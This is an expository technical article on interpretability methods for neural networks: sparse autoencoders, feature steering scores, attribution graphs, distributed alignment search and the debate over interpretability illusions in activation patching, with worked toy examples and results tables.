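*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which a network can read such a code without error. To read a concept, we take the dot product of the activity with that concept's arrow and replace any negative result with zero. If only "red" is present, at strength 1, the dot products for "dog", "red" and "Paris" are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the readings are 0, 1 and 0 and the interference disappears. The table gives the three readings in the same order, before and after ablating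 each neuron.

| Concept present | Both neurons working | Neuron 1 set to zero | Neuron 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Paris | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |

Removing neuron 2 lowers the reading for "red" from 1 to 0.25 and the reading for "Paris" by the same amount. It also makes each concept produce a false signal for the other. A researcher who tested only for "red" might wrongly conclude that this neuron stores "red". To remove "red" alone, the researcher has to subtract its arrow, which changes both neurons.

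The code works only if concepts rarely occur together. When "dog" and "red" are both present at strength 1, each is read as 0.5. When all three concepts are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel, and no method of reading can tell this state from one with no concept present.

Neurons can be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, each lying along one neuron's axis. Rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the features still don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the feature directions overlap and whether a decoder can still recover each feature, not by how individual neurons respond.

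### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In a real model, nobody knows the arrows in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates them from recorded activity in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

feature activities: a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is the model's activity at one place, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

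loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activities)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards using few features. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest activities. The researcher doesn't specify the concepts in advance, and has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. The dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features, 32 times the number of dimensions in the layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B they were trained on.

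Suppose an SAE has learned the three arrows exactly, and the activity is (−0.4, 0.9). Only "red" gets a positive reading, 0.98, so the reconstruction is 0.98 times the "red" arrow, or (−0.49, 0.85), and the error is (0.09, 0.05). To ablate "red", a researcher sets its activity to zero and passes the error on to the next layer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) do this in *Steering LLMs?*, computing the error before the change and adding it back afterwards so that the intervention alters only the chosen feature. If the researcher leaves the error out, the intervention also deletes everything the SAE failed to capture.

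The usual measure of that failure, the share of variance explained, can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) found that a few very large activity values can put up to 99.9 per cent of a layer's variance along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction scores well whatever else it misses. One SAE explained 99.96 per cent of the variance overall but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

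### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Researchers usually learn what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Many also chose features for steering this way. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this was a poor way to choose them, and gave each feature separate scores for its response to input and its effect on output.

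Both scores start from a list of 20 tokens. To make it, Arad and colleagues apply the model's last normalisation and last matrix to the feature's direction alone and keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits. The list therefore reflects only the feature's direct contribution.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active and note the token where it peaks in each:

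input score = share of these peak tokens that are on the feature's list

For the output score, they run the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increase the feature's activity by ten times the largest feature activity on that prompt. They then find the token on the list that the model now ranks highest, and compute

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability of that token

output score = P with the feature increased − P without the change

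Because the vocabulary is very large, the rank factor is close to 1 for any token with a noticeable probability. The output score is therefore roughly the probability, after the increase, of the most likely token on the feature's list.

A feature's input and output scores can differ greatly. One feature in layer 8 activates most strongly on words like "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues increased it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, has "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Increasing it by a suitable amount made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

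Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2, which came to 2,600 in the 2-billion-parameter version and 4,200 in the 9-billion one. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have the reverse. The few features that scored high on both tended to promote words that go with the ones at the top of their list; for example, one with "contact" at the top made the model write "lenses".

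The definitions make some of this separation inevitable. A feature gets a high input score only if the tokens that activate it are the ones its direction favours. To score high on output as well, it would have to make the model repeat the word it had just read, which is seldom the right continuation. A feature with an input score of zero may still respond very reliably to some kind of context, because the score shows only that the tokens that activate the feature differ from the ones it promotes.

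Many features in the middle layers scored low on both measures but may still have important effects. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature can change what a position attends to, or how much later positions attend to it, without matching any recognisable token on the input or output side.

### The gain in steering

To test whether the output score picks out useful features, Arad and colleagues steered 50 prompts with each feature and counted how many tokens from its list appeared in the continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding features at random made no significant difference. Some of the gain comes from favouring late layers, where the average was already about 0.8. The score and the test use the same list of tokens, so we would expect some agreement between them.

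AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a more independent test. A language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction, and the benchmark combines the three ratings with a harmonic mean. Wu and colleagues had found that simple methods outperformed SAEs. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and then discarded features with low output scores:

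| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares their filtered result with the figures from Wu and colleagues. The filter multiplied the score from their own rerun by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31. It also removes concepts whose features score badly, whereas the other methods have to handle every concept. Even so, filtering with a score that needs one run per feature and no labelled examples nearly closed the gap with LoRA in layer 20.

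Jørgensen and Hansen reached a similar level by a different method, which casts doubt on the idea that activity is a poor guide to effect. They suspected that many features simply had bad labels, so they matched features with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched a tag if it was active on much of the text in posts with that tag. Steering with these features came close to LoRA for several of the sites but was still behind prompting. The results were only modestly lower without the output score, which they had used as an extra filter.

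The two groups measured different things, which helps reconcile their findings. Arad and colleagues' input score depends on the single token where a feature is most active, while Jørgensen and Hansen counted how often a feature was active across a whole post. A feature that stays active throughout a discussion of baseball is more likely to represent the topic than one that responds to a particular word. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength for each feature, which may account for some of their improvement.

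Other ways of picking features without intervening on them can fail badly. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared a coefficient used to discover features with the measured effect of steering them. For the features with the largest coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect and had the wrong sign in 21 to 50 per cent of cases, depending on the setting.

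Interventions can mislead as well. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which an SAE's direction pointed the opposite way from the true feature. Increasing it pushed the output into a range that the network sets to zero, so the measured effect was zero until the researchers corrected the sign. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites evidence that the same steering can have different effects on different prompts, sometimes the opposite of the intended one. An output score from one neutral prompt can't detect this variation.

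### Tracing Dallas to Austin

The output score measures one feature's effect on the next word, but not how features combine to produce an answer. Anthropic's attribution graphs are an attempt to map that process for a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model first identified Texas or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

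The companion paper on methods, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explains how to build a graph:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts what the MLPs will output instead of reconstructing activity at one place. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.
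2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model, which only approximates the original.
3. Run the original model on the chosen prompt and add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation at their values from this run. The replacement now matches the original exactly, but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, only on this input.
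4. Compute the connection from each feature to each later one as the first feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight. A feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the next feature's input.
5. Remove the connections and features with little influence on the answer, and group related features by hand.

In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and a group of features that promotes the names of capitals together activate a group that promotes "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

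The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. They inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "Austin" groups but hardly affected the group for capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals made the model answer with something other than a capital. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

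The swap is the strongest evidence for the intermediate step, because a model relying only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not be expected to name California's capital. Some of the other checks are weaker than they appear. The way Lindsey and colleagues intervene guarantees that any direct effect on features before a certain layer agrees with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer. Ameisen and colleagues say that they usually alter whole groups of features and choose the range of layers with the largest effect, so the experiments confirm the direction of an effect better than its size.

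### What the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The largest Haiku transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. In a smaller 18-layer research model, the replacement model without error nodes chose the same next token as the original on half the test prompts. These prompts were fairly demanding, since the original got them right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

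Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines them as follows:

- The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged with more weight on the nodes that influence the answer most.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence running from the prompt's tokens to the answer that passes through no error node at all.

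The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because gaps accumulate along a path. If every node receives 90 per cent of its input from understood sources, only about 66 per cent (0.9⁴) of the influence is still understood after four steps. One graph published by Ameisen and colleagues scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The best design in *Cross-Layer TopK* averaged 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts, so about 38 per cent of the influence still passed through error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The three used different models and prompts, so these scores can't be used to rank them.

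These scores measure gaps in the replacement, not whether it works the same way as the original. To test that, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the original model and compared the results with the graphs. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Influence also predicted the effect on the output significantly better than the size of a feature's activity did. But when they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the results agreed reasonably well one layer later and diverged increasingly after that.

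The graphs also treat the attention weights as fixed, so they can't show why the model attended to a particular word. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but omits how the model found it. A graph of GPT-2 small's name circuit would also omit how the S-inhibition heads change where the name mover heads attend. By default the graphs include only active features, so they can also miss features that matter because they were suppressed.

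### Are the features real?

Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts into narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. In a related problem, feature absorption, a narrow feature replaces a broader one on some inputs, so a feature for American cities can fail to activate on New York and Los Angeles. Ablating one feature may then have little effect because related features remain. Smaller dictionaries split concepts less but capture less of the model's computation.

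Grouping features is a partial remedy. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) automatically grouped SAE features in Gemma 2 2B by linking features in neighbouring layers whose activity rose and fell together. They then ablated the group for the country in a question and amplified the group for another country. The model gave the other country's capital, currency or language in 96 per cent of cases. Swapping one verb for another, in tasks such as giving a past tense or a synonym, worked in only 48 per cent. Written descriptions of the individual features often did not help to find these groups. None of the descriptions for the groups from prompts about Spain mentioned Spain.

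Features can also change from one training run to the next. In models with massive activity values, Delisle and Tan found that on average 47 of the 50 most important features in one SAE had no match in a second, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. They traced much of this to the single dominant direction, which each SAE rebuilt from a different set of features. When they removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, two runs shared 73–99.5 per cent of their top 50 features, up from 4–39.5 per cent. Much of the instability therefore came from a correctable fault in the training method.

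The features an SAE misses are harder to detect, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well while missing most of the rare concepts, which may be the ones that matter when looking for unusual behaviour.

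Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models with some parts held at or near random values. These did about as well as ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). One version was only partly random, because each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that allows a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any useful direction. The comparison shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, though it does not show that ordinary SAE features are meaningless. To test a particular feature, a researcher still has to change it in the original model and measure the effect. Researchers can also search directly for a subspace that carries a chosen variable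 instead of relying on a ready-made dictionary.

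## Patching a direction rather than a unit

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), a widely used way to search for such a subspace. The researcher first writes a hypothesis about how the network reaches its answer as a short algorithm. DAS then looks for directions in a layer's activity that behave like one of the algorithm's variables.

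### Learning a rotation

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a two-neuron network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The network is right on all four possible inputs. We hypothesise that it stores the two inputs separately and then combines them. To test whether neuron 1 stores the first input, we run the network on (0, 1), the base input, but give neuron 1 the value it has on (1, 1), the source input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now behave as if both inputs were 1. But h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the answer is "false".

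The test fails because the weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, which mixes both inputs into each neuron. Rotating the activity back by 20 degrees gives two coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂. If we swap the first coordinate and then rotate forward again by 20 degrees, the activity is (0.60, 1.28), the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

The usual score for such tests is interchange intervention accuracy:

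accuracy = share of base–source pairs on which the network, after the swap, gives the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap

This network has 16 such pairs. Swapping the rotated coordinate gives the predicted answer on all 16, and swapping neuron 1 gives it on 15. The second score is less impressive than it looks, since a network that always answered "false" would match the prediction on 12.

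In a real layer nobody knows the rotation in advance, so DAS learns it:

1. Choose a layer, a variable of the algorithm and the number of dimensions to swap.
2. For many pairs of inputs, work out what the algorithm would answer if the variable had its source value and everything else its base value.
3. Run the network on both inputs, rotate both activities, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate back and let the later layers compute as usual.
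4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns how many dimensions to swap. With a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

patched activity = base activity + (source reading − base reading) × v

where a reading is the dot product of an activity with v.

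Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network trained to output "true" when two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, as in (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D). They hypothesised that the network first computes whether each pair is equal. In a layer of 16 neurons, DAS found subspaces for these two intermediate results with 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the best result using groups of whole neurons and 50 per cent for guessing. They could not break the first pair's subspace down into one that stored the identity of the first object, so it seemed to represent equality itself.

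The result was different for BERT, a language model. DAS found a subspace that behaved like the variable "the first word implies the second", as "dog" implies "mammal", with 100 per cent accuracy. But this subspace could be split almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

DAS can also find structure that training did not create. Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks that performed at chance. It failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because there were more random mechanisms to search through.

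### A direction that works by an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can produce the predicted output by a route the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example copies a number x to the output through three neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is always 0. Neuron 3 accounts for all of the input's effect on the output. The table shows the results for a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

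| Direction patched | Activity after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of neurons 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone does nothing, but patching the direction halfway between them changes the output as much as patching neuron 3. The activity along this direction differs between the two inputs only because neuron 1 differs, but patching it adds 2 to both neurons. The output weights double the change in neuron 2, so the output rises by 4. Interchange intervention accuracy is the same for this direction and neuron 3, because patching either one gives the source's number on every pair.

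Makelov and colleagues call neuron 1 "disconnected", neuron 2 "dormant", and the apparent discovery of x in a mixture of the two an "interpretability illusion". They then looked for an example of this illusion in GPT-2 small, using the name task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which respond to that signal. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed little.

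They used DAS to find one direction for the position signal in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both on new names and sentence templates. They measured how much patching each direction reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A fall of 100 per cent brings the average difference to zero, and a larger fall makes the model favour the wrong name on average.

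| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
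| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so variation in at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity has no effect on its output. The learned direction gets most of its effect from variation in these dimensions, as the mixture does in the three-neuron network. Patching the whole MLP copies everything from the source, yet it slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. In the residual stream, the direction hardly depended on activity that has no effect on the name movers.

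Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Such a direction can therefore exist even when the MLP has learned nothing about the task. They expect to find one in almost any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

This could explain why Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts in layers where causal tracing had found little. Makelov and colleagues found single directions in GPT-2 XL's MLPs that could be used to replace one fact with another, such as putting the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that the output weights map to zero. They showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction. Without the part mapped to zero, this intervention had a rewrite score below 0.001.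 An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their strongest counterexample applies the test for illusions to neuron 3, which everyone agrees is the right answer in the three-neuron network.

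The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the output, which is the part perpendicular to the output weights, and checks whether the effect of patching survives. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of neuron 3's direction that lies along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 per cent of the original effect, so by this test neuron 3 is an illusion too.

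The result depends on whether we rescale the remaining part to length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does this and say it would make neuron 3 look even worse, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result:

| Direction | Rise in output | Without the ignored part | Without the ignored part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Mixture of neurons 1 and 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |

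With rescaling, both directions keep their full effect, because the same line is left in each case. Without it, the mixture does better than neuron 3. The counterexample therefore shows that the test can't identify the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. The test is less limited in GPT-2, where the MLP's output weights respond to up to 768 independent directions. Wu and colleagues point out that even there, some natural variation in a good representation may lie in dimensions that have no effect through the next weights.

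They also argue that the three-neuron network has more than one correct description. It can be described as copying x once, through neuron 3, or in rotated coordinates as x − x + x, where the mixture of neurons 1 and 2 contributes x and the perpendicular direction, neuron 1 minus neuron 2, contributes −x. In the second description, the patch separates two real contributions that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of description is arbitrary in their toy network, but reply that the equivalent rotation in a language model would have to mix the activity of separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They also think it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating components contains contributions that almost exactly cancel.

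Wu and colleagues regard the GPT-2 result, an accuracy of 4.2 per cent, as a failed search rather than a misleading success. Their own search gave a similar 4 per cent for the MLP but about 70 per cent for the residual stream. They also warn, correctly, that the logit difference can fall by half when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Reducing it by 46.7 per cent leaves odds of about 6 to 1, so the direction has a substantial effect even if it rarely changes the answer.

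Wu and colleagues' objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction only had to make the model return the source's answer for that pair. Many directions could probably do that, but few of them would work for other facts. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements but disagree about whether a route counts as part of the network's mechanism if ordinary inputs never produce a net effect through it. The result for the whole MLP is good evidence against the learned direction as an explanation of how GPT-2 chooses a name on an ordinary prompt, but someone could still use the direction to change that choice.

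### Activity outside the natural range

In the three-neuron network, ordinary inputs always give neurons 1 and 3 equal activity and leave neuron 2 at zero, so the patched activity (3, 2, 1) can't occur without an intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied how often patching produces such states and when they matter.

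They first proved that swapping individual coordinates can take activity outside its natural range for nearly every shape that range might have. Suppose the natural activities of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

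The general proof is about sets of activities that are closed under such swaps, meaning that no swap produces a point outside the set. Replacing one coordinate at a time can build any combination of naturally occurring coordinate values, so a closed set must contain every such combination. The only convex sets (sets without dents or holes) that do are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. In any other convex set, some swap produces a point outside the set. The proof doesn't show how often this happens, which depends on the inputs and the coordinates.

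Grant and colleagues then tested three methods of altering activity in Llama-based language models. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to the activity, the second replaces the activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the third is Boundless DAS. They compared the altered activities with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one set must move to match another set. All three methods produced activities that were further from the natural ones than one set of natural activities was from another. They also mention that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied feature values by up to 15 in some experiments.

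Unnatural activity is often harmless. A change in dimensions that no later computation uses does not affect the output. A change to a variable that affects later layers only through its sign may also be harmless. Suppose such a variable is 1 on short sentences and 3 on long ones. Giving a long sentence the value 1 creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the later layers respond as they would to 3 because both values are positive.

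Other changes activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural inputs. Their example has three units whose activities add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. Natural inputs from class A activate unit 1 or unit 2, while those from class B activate none of the three. To turn class B into class A, the researcher adds the difference between the two classes' average activities in the layer below. The score becomes positive for both class B inputs in the example, as predicted, but for one of them the whole score comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the patch had reproduced the mechanism for class A.

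They recommend projecting the patched activity back onto the region between natural class A activities, which removes the response of unit 3. But this is not a clean test. The projected point lies halfway between the two natural class A examples, where the network's score is zero. The projection would therefore also remove the effect on the other class B input, which came through unit 1, a normal part of the mechanism.

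A patch can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts, and no finite set of tests can cover every context. In an extended version of the network with a third class, C, the same patch produces class A when a separate context value is low. At a context value of 0.8, it produces class C, although no natural input in the example would produce C at that value.

Grant and colleagues propose reducing the problem by changing how DAS is trained. For each swap, they average the natural activities on inputs that already have the intended combination of variables. They then add a term to the training loss that penalises the distance between the patched activity and this average:

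total loss = DAS loss + ε × distance from the natural average

Here "distance" combines the squared distance with a measure of the difference in direction. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training only on a version of the distance term cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The rotations learned this way also transferred better to classes they had not been trained on.

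This makes hidden pathways less likely but can't rule them out, because even a small departure may activate one. The method also requires natural examples of the intended combination, and it penalises harmless departures along with harmful ones.

### When a part changes the output more than the whole

In the GPT-2 table, patching one direction of the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, but patching the entire stream lowered it by only 123.6 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how patching part of the stream can have a larger effect than patching all of it.

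Let Δ be the change in a layer's activity between the base and source inputs, and let w be the gradient of the output score, which points in the direction that raises the score fastest. For small changes, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

effect of d = (w · d) × (d · Δ)

The effects of patching each direction in a full orthogonal set add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction's effect can therefore be larger than the whole state's only if the other directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign.

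Suppose Δ is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1). Patching the whole state changes the score by 1, and so does patching along Δ. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The halfway direction has a larger effect than Δ because it also moves the activity along the second axis, where the two inputs don't differ, not because it represents the concept more cleanly.

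If all the pairs of inputs share one output direction, the largest possible effect depends only on the angle θ between Δ and w:

largest effect / effect of the whole state = ½ × (1 + 1 / cos θ)

The ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.3 at 79.7 degrees, the median angle in the tasks with two possible answers. At 90 degrees, patching the whole state has no effect but patching along the halfway direction still does, which is the illusion Makelov and colleagues described.

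Training can favour such directions. DAS normally uses cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the predicted answer, so it favours effects larger than the network's own. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error that is lowest when the patch has the same effect as replacing the whole input. They tested 14 models on 90 tasks, first patching the final state from which the model computes its answer. Patching all of that state is equivalent to replacing the input.

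With cross-entropy, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than replacing the input in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The median ratio was between 1.64 and 3.00, depending on the model. When training started from the same random directions but used squared error, the median distance from the target was 3 per cent. The network and the data were the same, so the training objective accounts for the difference.

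The pattern also held inside six smaller models, where patching the cross-entropy direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, patching the direction had an effect even though patching the whole state showed no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the input.

In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B processed a film review containing the words "I cherished it". Replacing the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 had about 10 per cent of the effect of replacing the input, while patching the learned direction had 86 per cent. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the later attention weights at their original values, the direction's effect fell to 9 per cent, which shows that it had worked mainly by changing where later heads attended.

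This affects how we should read published comparisons. On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate concepts, the median score of DAS is 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching. Scores based on accuracy can hide the same excess, because accuracy can't rise any further once every answer is right. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting three things with any learned effect:

- the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, both alone and together with one other region of the sentence
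- the ratio of the learned effect to that effect
- the learned effect with later attention weights held fixed

If whole-state patching has no effect, they advise against treating the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. This is sensible, though the test could still give a false negative in a network that needs information from three regions at once. A normal ratio doesn't prove that a direction is the right one, because in the three-neuron network the mixture has exactly the same effect as patching the whole layer. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has an excess but is otherwise well supported, so an excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong.

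### More than one explanation

DAS allows only rotations, which are linear, so it may miss a variable that a network stores along a curve. More flexible maps could capture such a variable, but Tanyel and Ayvaz cite 2025 work by Sutter and colleagues showing that the test becomes meaningless if the maps are unrestricted. Almost any algorithm that gives the right answers can then be aligned with the network.

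The two-neuron network shows why. It adds its two activities and compares the sum with 1.8. Suppose someone claims that it instead computes two other variables, whether the inputs differ and whether at least one of them is 1, and answers "true" if at least one is 1 and they don't differ. This algorithm also gives the right answer on all four inputs. An unrestricted map can link its variables to the network's activity like a lookup table:

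| Inputs differ? | At least one is 1? | Activity (h₁, h₂) | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | (0, 0) | False |
| Yes | Yes | (−0.34, 0.94) or (0.94, 0.34) | False |
| No | Yes | (0.60, 1.28) | True |
| Yes | No | (−1, −1) | False |

The last combination is impossible for real inputs, but a swap can create it. The map can assign it to any activity that makes the network answer "false", such as (−1, −1). Every swap then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts, so the accuracy is 100 per cent, but this result comes from the map rather than from the network running the algorithm. The construction works whenever different inputs produce different activities and each possible answer has at least one activity that leads to it.

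A single direction can't represent "the inputs differ" in this network. The reading on (1, 1) is the sum of the readings on (0, 1) and (1, 0). To represent the difference, the reading on (1, 1) would have to be zero, as it is on (0, 0), and the other two readings would have to be equal and nonzero, but two equal nonzero numbers can't sum to zero. Restricting the map to straight directions therefore rules out this false explanation.

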